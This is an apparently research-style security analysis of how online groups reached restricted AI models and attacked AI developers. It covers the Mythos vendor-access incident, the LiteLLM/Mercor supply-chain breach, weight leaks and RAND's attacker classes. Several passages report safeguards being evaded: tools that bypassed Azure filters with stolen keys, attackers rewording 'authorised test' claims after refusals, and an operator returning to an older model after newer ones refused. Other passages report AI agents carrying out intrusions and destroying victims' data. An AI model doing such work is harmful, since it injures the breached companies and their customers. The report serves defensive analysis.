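The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos, but it can't show what the members had done with it over the previous two weeks, how many people had used the login, or whether anyone had passed it on. The members also had an obvious reason to call their use harmless, because they didn't have the company's permission.

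Their story is still plausible. Someone who collects unreleased models wants to try them, and a simple website is a typical first test of a model that writes code. Requests for attack programs would have been more likely to attract attention, so even a member with worse intentions had a reason to start with websites.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems or gone beyond the vendor's. The vendor's identity was unclear at the time, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

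Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published four months later in August, probably gives the outcome of the investigation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarised the relevant part. Someone outside Anthropic tipped the company off in April. Anthropic then established that a handful of people working for its data-labelling suppliers had used a flaw to obtain an API key, which is a long password that lets a program use a model. They had used the key on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no model weights, reached no customer data and did not get into the company's core network.

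This incident is probably the same one that involved the Discord group, although neither The Next Web's summary nor ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, connects the two. The month, the contractors and the model all match. The length of time also matches, since Mythos was exposed for roughly two weeks and Bloomberg published its story exactly two weeks after the launch.

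The details of the two accounts match less well. The news reports mentioned a guessed address and a contractor who evaluates models, while Anthropic described data labellers and a flaw in a data collection platform. The reporters' source may have simplified the story, or may not have known exactly how the access worked. The access could also have involved both a guessed address and a stolen key, because a program usually needs an address and a key to reach a model.

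If the two accounts describe the same incident, getting in on launch day was less difficult than it sounds. According to The Next Web, the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos was reachable through it for only about two of them. The contractors may already have been using other models that way and tried the new one when it appeared. That would also fit the group's claim about other unreleased models.

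Anthropic's account is worse than the group's in one respect, because it says the contractors' Mythos ran without the biological classifiers, separate filters that stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Mowshowitz agreed that probably nobody had used the access for biological weapons, but was more worried about distillation, which means training another model on Mythos's answers.

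Distillation by this group also seems unlikely. ai.rud.is reported that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and makes the copying model noticeably better at high-risk work. Collecting that many in two weeks would have taken more than 700 a day. A few hobbyists typing requests would struggle to reach that rate. A script could do it easily, but would probably have stood out in the logs that Anthropic reviewed.

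Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, gives the group's story a little more support. All its cases involved other Claude models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Mythos or the closely related Fable. But that finding depends on how well Anthropic could see what people were doing. The contractors used a vendor's environment rather than the service ordinary customers use, and Anthropic had missed them there for two weeks.

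Anthropic had missed a larger problem on the same platforms: from May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from the contractors who give feedback on its models. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had this access and that there were about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the record of what they would have caught.

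Anthropic later had another of its models search the stored conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

No online group is known to have exploited this gap, but doing so would have required little or no hacking. The outside vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have been hired by one of them. For a patient member of a group like the one on Discord, applying for a job may be easier than finding a flaw in a data platform.

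### The Mercor breach

The Mercor data that reportedly helped the group came from a different kind of attack, one that didn't require deceiving a Mercor employee. It started with LiteLLM, an open-source component that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. Programs that use LiteLLM usually hold keys to several of those models, which makes it attractive to thieves.

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the public index of Python packages. They gained the access they needed to publish by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their automatic build process. The malicious versions were available for only a few hours, but any computer that installed one ran code that searched it for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers.

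LiteLLM's developers gave their security scanner access to publishing credentials it didn't need, and many companies' systems installed new versions automatically, without waiting to see whether anyone reported a problem. Running a security scanner and keeping software up to date are standard advice. Both practices helped the attackers here, but a company that stopped doing either would probably be worse off.

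Security researchers attributed the poisoning to TeamPCP, the group whose two suspected members Australian police arrested that August. Mercor confirmed the breach at the end of March and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. By then someone using the Lapsus$ name had claimed the theft and was offering the data for sale. The seller put the data at about four terabytes, including source code, a database and recorded video interviews with job applicants. It is unclear how the two groups were connected. TeamPCP may have passed stolen keys to the people behind the Lapsus$ name, or some of the same people may have used both names.

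The Mercor breach worried AI developers because of what the company knew about their work. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to label data, and the instructions these experts receive can reveal which skills a developer is trying to improve and how it measures success. WIRED reported in early April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said the breach had not affected its users' data.

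Several leading developers used Mercor, so one break-in put secrets from all of them at risk, much as the Okta break-in had done with Okta's customers.

If Bloomberg's source was right, the breach also helped the Discord group reach Mythos on 7 April, two weeks after the poisoned component appeared on 24 March. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* described the Mercor information as publicly available, so the group would not have needed any contact with the thieves. A naming pattern would have been of little use to an extortionist, but it was what a group looking for hidden models needed. A developer whose supplier has lost data should therefore work out what somebody else could guess from that data and change whatever it can, including addresses, which are easy to change.

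### Model weights that got out

Online groups had been passing around model weights for years before Mythos. In October 2022 someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-written stories and anime-style pictures. The company's source code and new image model soon appeared for download on the anonymous forum 4chan. NovelAI acknowledged a breach of its account on the code-hosting site GitHub and of "secondary repositories".

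NovelAI could not undo the theft of its model weights. Hobbyists ran the model at home and merged it into their own models, which other people then merged again. NovelAI stayed in business because many customers preferred to pay for a service rather than set up a model themselves. The stolen model was also less exclusive than it sounds, because NovelAI had built it on Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download.

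Meta's LLaMA language models leaked without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered the models to researchers who applied for access, and sent the weights to those it approved. A week later someone posted a download link on 4chan. That person had presumably been approved or knew someone who had been. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which at two bytes each comes to 130 gigabytes, less than Lapsus$ took from Samsung. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

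Meta had relied on the research licence to prevent copying, but a licence only gives the owner grounds to complain afterwards, if the owner can identify who did it. The commercial damage seems to have been small, because Meta released the next version for anyone to download that July.

A model from the French developer Mistral leaked in a similar way. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called "miqu" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a link to it circulated on 4chan. Hobbyists began to suspect its origin because it did so well in their tests. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file to the customer who received it. Mensch did not demand that the file be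 removed and jokingly suggested that the poster credit Mistral.

Mistral could joke about the leak because the model was old. If a company had lost its best model just after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it, a watermark would only have helped it identify the person to sue.

### Stolen and shared access

A group can also use a model without having its weights. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people over a scheme to sell access to its Azure OpenAI service, which gives companies paid access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft, the sellers collected API keys belonging to its paying customers, including some that customers had left in public places. They then built software that let buyers use the keys to make images while avoiding the service's safeguards. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

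Microsoft called the network Storm-2139. In February 2025 it named four alleged members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said that some people made the tools, others adapted and sold them, and the rest bought access. The network was more commercial than the Mythos group, but it was still a loose network that met online, with no state or employer known to be behind it.

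The legitimate customers were victims too, because the use was charged to their accounts. Their keys also made the traffic look legitimate, at least until someone read the requests. Microsoft could cancel the keys once it found them, and a court order let it seize a website that the sellers depended on. After the seizure, members of the network argued about who the defendants were, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawsuit disrupted this group, but anyone else who finds a key in public code can do the same.

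OpenAI had invited several hundred artists to test Sora, its video generation model, before its release. In November 2024, some of them put up a page on Hugging Face that let anyone generate videos using the testers' access. They also published an open letter complaining that OpenAI was using artists as unpaid testers and for publicity. OpenAI shut off access for all the testers after about three hours.

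Ordinary vetting would probably have missed these testers, as it missed Jack Teixeira. They had a grievance against the company and access they could share in an afternoon. Their protest had to be public, which made them easy to catch. The Discord group, which shared its access quietly, kept it for two weeks.

Both companies shut off the access quickly once they knew about it, so response speed explains little of the difference between three hours and two weeks. A developer that wants to shorten the next incident should spend more on detecting misuse than on responding to it.

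### Internal information

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023. The hacker read a forum in which employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

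It isn't clear that a group was involved. The case belongs here because a private individual gained access to know-how a competitor would value, and the public heard nothing about it for more than a year. Research discussions are harder to protect than model weights because researchers need to read each other's ideas to do their jobs, while hardly anyone needs to copy a complete model to a laptop.

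AI developers sometimes expose information about unreleased models without anyone breaking in. Weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, a security lapse left details of the model in a publicly accessible database, where journalists at Fortune found them. People who hunt for unreleased models look for this kind of mistake.

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out Lapsus$'s theft from Nvidia, which makes chips for AI developers. "Unknown" means that nobody has established the motive publicly.

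| Case | Asset | Route | Motive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Weights and source code | Break-in to code repositories | Unknown | Permanent public copies |
| OpenAI forum, early 2023 | Internal research discussions | Break-in to internal messaging | Unknown | No known publication; secret until July 2024 |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights | Someone passed on copies meant for approved researchers | Unknown | Permanent public copies |
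| Mistral, January 2024 | Weights of an older model | Employee of an early customer | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | Permanent public copies |
| Azure OpenAI, 2024 | Paid access to models | Customers' stolen API keys | Money | Lawsuit, website seized, four people named |
| OpenAI's Sora, November 2024 | Access to an unreleased model | Invited testers shared their access | Protest | OpenAI ended the access after about three hours |
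| Mercor, March 2026 | Source code, personal data and possibly developers' training projects | Poisoned open-source component | Money | Data offered for sale; Meta paused its work |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access to a restricted model | Contractor's access and a guessed address | Curiosity, according to the group | About two weeks of use; no weights taken |

No public case appears to show an online group stealing the weights of a leading closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights to itself. The NovelAI case is closest in method, but NovelAI was a small company and its model was a modified version of a public one. Meta and Mistral had given copies of their models to outsiders, who apparently leaked them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not normally send testers the weights of their best models, so a dishonest tester would have no weights to leak.

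The developers' defences may deserve some of the credit. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designs its weight protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, which would cover nearly everyone in the table. But the number of failed attempts is unknown, as it was for Lapsus$, so the record can't show how well those defences work.

If an online group had stolen a leading model, the theft would probably have become public, because these groups usually publish or sell what they take, and a leading model would be the most impressive thing any of them had ever posted. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence against theft by someone who wanted to use the weights privately. That thief would have kept quiet and, judging by the forum intrusion, the victim might have too.

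## How much does AI add to what a small group can do?

Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia nine months before ChatGPT came out, so amateur groups did not need AI to get into large companies. By 2026 a member could hand much of the work to an agent, a program in which an AI model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next. This might make amateurs a more dangerous class of attacker, or it might only let them attempt more attacks of the same kind.

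AI can let a group attempt more attacks with the skills its members already have. If one attempt in a hundred works, a group that makes ten times as many will succeed about ten times as often. AI can also give novices skills they lack, such as writing a program that exploits a software flaw. And it can make deception more convincing, with better-written messages or a copy of someone's voice.

### What novices have managed

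The best evidence that AI adds new skills comes from one attacker's own files. In June 2026, OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* described what security researchers found on a friend's server, which the attacker had taken over to attack others. He left more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5, which was at least one generation old by then.

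Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes researchers as saying that the attacker often typed only "vague, low-skill prompts". Claude looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws and wrote the programs to exploit them. It also ranked his victims by how much ransom they might pay. He had copied a web developer's entire server with Claude already set up on it.

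Across all those sessions, Codex recorded one policy violation and Claude recorded nine. The attacker claimed to be doing an authorised security test, and when a model refused, he repeated the claim in milder words. A model can do little to check such a claim, because paid testers make the same requests.

AI did not make up for the hacker's carelessness. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reported that the logs revealed his identity and location in Addis Ababa. He had edited his CV on one of the servers he broke into, according to flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, an opinionated blog post.

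Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study of logs that many attackers left behind, found that a person's existing skill largely determines how much AI helps. One user with little understanding of programming got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. But the tool kept failing, and each time the user had to persuade the model to fix it. A somewhat more experienced user had an AI agent try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked.

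The teenagers in the Japanese cases were not obviously novices. In February 2025 Tokyo police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 over break-ins at the phone company Rakuten Mobile. The boys had allegedly bought stolen passwords in bulk, written a program to try them with help from ChatGPT, and used the accounts to open more than 100 phone lines for resale. In December 2025 the same police force arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack that exposed the data of about seven million customers of the internet café chain Kaikatsu Club. Police said he had also used ChatGPT, but he had taught himself to program in primary school and had won a prize in a security contest, so he might have managed without it.

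### What controlled tests add

Experiments can show what the same person would have done without AI, which real-world cases cannot. But public experiments on novice hackers are rare, and the best-known one is out of date. In 2024, Meta gave two hacking challenges of similar difficulty to 62 of its employees, half of whom had hacking experience. They could use the internet for both challenges, and for the second they could also use Meta's Llama 3 405B model. Neither the experienced group nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

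That result is weak evidence about 2026, because the volunteers had a chatbot to ask for advice, while the Addis Ababa attacker had agents that did the work. Everyone also took the AI round second, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on hacking tasks. In early 2024 the best models could do about one in ten of its apprentice-level tasks, and by late 2025 they could do about half. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the same attack would take a person about 20 hours.

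Experts set up the test, and the simulated network had no security staff trying to stop the attack. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can supply the technical skills, but weaker evidence that a teenager would get the same performance from it against a company that actively defends itself.

### How many targets one person can attack

There is stronger evidence that AI lets a small group attempt more attacks. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), a report for the security firm Gambit, reconstructs a campaign from the attacker's server. A single operator, who wrote instructions in Chinese, ran three open-source agent programs against hundreds of online retailers. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the operator launched 105 attacks and breached at least 27 companies to some degree. The agents took at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records from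 two companies.

Unlike the Lapsus$ review, those figures include a count of attempts. If each attack had a different target, about one in four succeeded. The $25 in the title is the average AI bill for scanning one target, whether or not the attack worked, so a success cost perhaps $100. Hiring a person to probe one company for a day would cost more than that in most countries.

The operator typed 1,951 short instructions over 260 sessions, only a few for each target, and left the tedious work to the agents. The operator asked in several of them whether a particular weakness could be used to run code, and so knew what to look for.

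A similar campaign followed in November, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the security firm SOCRadar. One operator used two of the same agent programs to attack 26 payment and affiliate companies, at about $3 per company, and stole 737,793 card numbers from three of them. SOCRadar did not link the attacks to a known group.

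Groups closer to the Com have made the same change. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. One broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The same person copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

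AI helped the Aurora ransomware gang less. Gambit found 28 chat sessions on a server that the gang had accidentally left open. They show Russian-speaking hackers using Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, to move around victims' networks in April and May 2026. A Reuters report in Claims Journal counted at least seven victims, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* gives Gambit's count as ten. Many commands failed at first, and the hackers had to refine them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. Sela told Reuters that the agent probably made them "30, 40, 50 percent faster". This is an expert's guess, but a gain of that size would help a gang without fundamentally changing what it can do.

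In an earlier case, someone stole 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies. Claims Journal reported that Gambit's researchers did not think a foreign government was behind it. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts nine agencies and describes a single capable operator who directed every stage.

| Attacker | AI used | Known victims | Investigator |
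|---|---|---|---|
| Novice in Addis Ababa | Claude Opus 4.5, some GPT-5.2-Codex | At least 14 companies | OALABS |
| Three Japanese boys | ChatGPT | Rakuten Mobile | Tokyo police |
| 17-year-old from Osaka | ChatGPT | Kaikatsu Club | Tokyo police |
| Operator in Mexico case | Claude, ChatGPT | Nine government agencies | Gambit |
| Aurora gang | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Seven to ten organisations | Gambit and Reuters |
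| Operator against retailers | Claude Opus 4.6, GLM, DeepSeek | At least 27 companies in six days | Sela at Gambit |
| Operator against payment companies | Two open-source agent programs | Card data from three companies | SOCRadar |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Claude, on stolen keys | At least 14 of 42 targets | Anthropic |

Most of these cases are public because the attacker left a server open or the AI company read the conversations. The table probably makes AI-assisted hackers look more careless than they are, because attackers who hid their servers and ran their own models would be missing from it.

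### Better deception

Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on a phishing email written by AI as on a traditional one, according to CSIS. AI-written emails should help a Russian-speaking gang more than the Com, whose members mostly write in English already and have moved from mass text messages to phone calls.

Voice cloning may also add little when a group calls an outsourced help desk, because the staff rarely know the client's employees by voice. It matters more when the target knows the person being impersonated. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent thieves about $25 million after a video call with convincing deepfakes of colleagues. A group could impersonate an AI researcher in the same way to deceive a teammate who would be suspicious of a stranger.

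AI may help more when a group tries to get its members hired. CSIS describes North Korean workers who used AI to invent identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and do the work of three or four jobs at once. They worked for a state, but the tools are commercially available. A member of an amateur group could use them to get hired as a data labeller and gain a login, and AI would also help with the labelling.

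### The break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old start-up, said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises the Washington Post's report. The agents exploited flaws in another company's business software that Anthropic used, and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to a fuller account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

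Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The agents then reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records, but no model weights, AI system code or customer conversations. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

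The days of failure and the 12 hours are consistent if the 12 hours began when Cathedral turned to the supplier's software. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed the findings for the Post, thought that the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

An unnamed US official described Cathedral as "a bunch of kids who have just started a company", but it had $160 million from investors, contracts with at least three federal agencies and permission to attack. The case therefore doesn't show what a Discord group could do. The agents failed against the software Anthropic wrote but succeeded against software it had bought, much as earlier groups had gained access through contractors.

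Criminals with less money have attempted more ambitious attacks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group, previously known for attacking hotel booking systems, that tricked one AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its keys. The group then used similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed. The contractors who used Mythos that spring had gained access with far less effort.

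### How long restricted skills stay restricted

Withholding a model delays attackers only until they can get one as good elsewhere, most obviously an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that estimate is right, an open-weight model with hacking skills like those of Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would appear in October or November. The lag is an average, so open-weight models could take more or less time to match any particular skill.

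flyingpenguin argues that restriction achieves nothing, partly because a security firm got eight open models to reproduce one of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. But it is easier to recognise a flaw that somebody has already found than to find it in a large program. Epoch's estimate implies a real delay, and half a year is long enough to fix many of the flaws a restricted model has found, if the people responsible actually install the fixes.

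Once someone has removed the safeguards from an open model, others can use it without knowing how to remove them. In July 2026 researchers at ThreatDown counted over 6,644 models labelled as free of safeguards on Hugging Face, according to SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*. But Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* found that attackers still most often misused commercial models, through paid or stolen accounts, rather than running their own. It called self-hosting "more aspirational than practical".

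The operator who attacked retailers did something in between, renting open models through an online service and so not needing expensive chips. The operator preferred Claude for directing the campaign and went back to Opus 4.6 after newer versions refused. The refusals suggest that Anthropic's safeguards had improved, but the return to Opus 4.6 shows that a safeguard on the newest model does limited good while the company still sells an older one that is capable enough.

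### Who gains most

CSIS cites the security firm CrowdStrike's assessment that mid-level attackers, such as established ransomware gangs, are "highly likely to benefit the most" from AI. They know enough to check a model's output but used to lack the staff to do everything at once. Novices, on this view, can't tell when the model is wrong. If that is right, AI should lead to many more break-ins by people who could already hack, while novices should mostly produce broken tools.

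Later cases largely fit this argument. The operators in Mexico and in the retail campaign knew what they were doing, and so, apparently, did the ShinyHunters affiliates. Cisco Talos reached much the same conclusion from its logs. But the case of the novice with 14 victims is a serious exception, and it exposes a weakness in the argument. An agent that writes a faulty attack program can run it, detect the failure and try again, so the user doesn't have to spot the mistake.

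Mistakes that don't show up as a failed command are harder for an agent to correct. At an Australian utility, Claude changed a firewall's settings during an intrusion and the firewall became unreachable, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*. In the retail campaign, an agent cleaning up after itself destroyed a victim's data. An experienced intruder would avoid both mistakes because they alert the victim. Novices may therefore get in more often than CSIS expected but still be bad at staying in, and their mistakes can do more damage than a skilled intruder would.

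CSIS called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". That description was fair when Anthropic had reported only one large case, but by September AI agents were attacking retailers for hours with little supervision.

Elze, who works for the security firm TrustedSec, argues in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (2026) that most organisations are breached through stolen passwords, phishing, exposed systems and flaws they already knew about, and that AI mainly shortens the time they have to fix these. If Elze is right, break-ins will become faster and more numerous but will exploit the same weaknesses.

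Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* found that AI was speeding up familiar attacks, with limited evidence of new kinds. Anthropic said none of the operations in its own report depended on an entirely new technique. A lone hacktivist came closest to an exception, exploiting a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, with Claude's help and taking over at least four sites. Even if the type of flaw is familiar, one person finding an unknown flaw is a change because companies have no fix to install.

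Anthropic goes further than Elze or CSIS and says that intent, more than sophistication, now separates criminals from states. If so, rankings of attackers by capability, such as RAND's, would need revising. The evidence supports Anthropic's claim for speed and the number of targets, but is weaker for the ability to stay hidden. The Russian espionage operator in Anthropic's report had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it, while one of the ShinyHunters affiliates exposed his server and passwords.

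For an AI developer, having less time to respond to an attack may matter before any increase in the attackers' capability does. In 2024, intruders spent days inside Transport for London's network. By contrast, a ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

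## Where do AI security frameworks place these groups?

When AI developers publish how they protect their models, some use terms from RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* to describe the attackers they expect to stop. The study's authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. They used the interviews and published cases to list 38 ways an attacker could reach a model's weights, then estimated how likely attackers of different strengths were to succeed with each.

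The attack routes range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and they fall into nine categories. Four involve ordinary computer security: running malicious code, using existing logins, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five involve physical entry, suppliers, people, networks that are hard to reach, and weaknesses specific to AI.

### Five classes of attacker

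RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
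| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the strongest states |

The classes describe operations, so one group's operations can fall into different classes. A capable hacker group's attack is OC2 when the group attacks at random or doesn't try very hard. RAND estimates that the strongest states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but save OC5 operations for a handful of targets. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal gangs, even though an insider may have no hacking skill, because it judged that protecting against either takes a similar investment.

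Each class has a matching security level. RAND (2024) defines SL1 as the level at which a system can probably stop OC1 attacks, SL2 as the level at which it can probably stop most OC2 attacks, and so on up to SL5. The levels are cumulative, and RAND offers them as benchmarks to adapt rather than a standard to comply with.

### What each class can probably do

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class, and each score stands for a range of probabilities. These are the estimates for the routes that matter most for online groups.

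| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Using exposed passwords or keys | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Expanding access after a break-in | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using a zero-day | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Tampering with outside code the company uses | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
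| Bribery | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extortion | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a member hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

The percentages are less exact than they look. RAND calls the scores a rough average of opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. Their opinions varied widely on bribery and other ways of using people. "Success" means a step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, though the attacker may still be far from getting them. RAND also explains the scores in two different ways, in one place as describing an arbitrary attacker in the class and in another as describing the attacker who is best at that route.

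RAND gives a hobbyist with $1,000 about even odds of deceiving someone at an average technology company, but its rating for bribery jumps from improbable in OC2 to probable in OC3.

This jump affects what companies build, because RAND placed the defences against each route at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Defences against deception therefore start at SL1, but defences against bribery only at SL3. RAND acknowledges that SL2 leaves out insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that decides it only has to worry about OC2 attackers will therefore not have planned for a bribed employee.

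### Where Lapsus$ fits

RAND cites Lapsus$'s theft from Microsoft as an example of a severe breach at an organisation that had spent heavily on security. The group's resources were modest. It used no known zero-days, it bought logins from other criminals, and Arion Kurtaj went from hacking Revolut to hacking Uber within two days. These resources seem to fit OC1 or OC2. The group's work on Active Directory probably took more skill than RAND's OC1 hobbyist has, so OC2 is the better match.

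Lapsus$'s budget is harder to place, because nobody has published the group's accounts. A $500 bribe to a phone shop employee fits within an OC1 budget. But the group advertised rates of up to $20,000 a week, and one week at that rate would cost twice what an OC2 attacker can spend on a whole operation. The group had eight to ten members, close to OC3's ten, but RAND means experienced professionals, and several Lapsus$ members were juveniles.

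RAND's estimates make Lapsus$'s thefts less surprising than they seem, which weakens the case for moving the group up a class. RAND estimates that an OC2 attacker has a 60 to 80% chance of deceiving someone and a 40 to 60% chance of expanding the access afterwards. If the two steps are independent, the attacker manages both 24 to 48% of the time. Microsoft and Nvidia were surely harder targets than average, but Lapsus$ attacked dozens of organisations, so even a much lower success rate would have produced some famous victims.

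These groups' recruitment of insiders doesn't fit RAND's OC2 category. RAND gives OC2 attackers at most a one-in-five chance of succeeding through bribery, yet Lapsus$ advertised for insiders, and some similar attackers paid them.

The mismatch arises mainly because RAND ranks attackers on a single scale. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, since attackers' money, skill, numbers, access and infrastructure can vary separately. Each class is defined as able to do everything the classes below it can, and the ability to bribe people first appears in OC3, along with a million dollars and ten professionals. Advertising for insiders on Telegram requires neither the money nor the professionals. Lapsus$ was good at handling people but fairly weak at most other things, so it doesn't fit anywhere on the scale.

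RAND's scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to take the risk. An adult professional with $10,000 might avoid offering bribes because an employee could report the offer to the police, but a 16-year-old who wants to be famous may not care. The low score could therefore be right for the typical OC2 hacker but too low for this group.

RAND also assumes that attackers in its three lower classes, apart from insiders, start with no access to the target, but amateur collectives can buy access from initial access brokers. This assumption matters less than the previous one but has a similar effect.

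RAND also scores one operation at a time, and warns that many attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds. If an advert for insiders has a 1% chance of working at any given company, and employees of 100 such companies see it, the chance that it works at one or more of them is 63%, assuming the outcomes are independent. The risk to any one AI developer from that advert is still 1%, but a group can keep finding insiders even if each attempt gets a low score.

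### Does the scheme apply to ordinary break-ins?

A defender of the scheme could say that RAND designed it to assess who could steal closely guarded weights, while Lapsus$ mostly stole source code that many employees could open. Breaking into a company's chat system doesn't show that a group could copy a frontier model.

This is a good argument about the security levels. At SL3, few people can reach the weights, and those who can must use software that makes copying difficult. An intruder who has fooled the help desk usually has an ordinary employee's account and would still have to do most of the work of reaching and copying the weights. No online group is publicly known to have stolen a leading closed model, which is at least consistent with the defender's view.

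It is a poor argument about RAND's estimates. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with ordinary commercial security, except where the attack route targets a special defence. Many of Lapsus$'s victims fit that description fairly well. If the bribery scores are too low for such a group attacking an ordinary company, the scores need correcting.

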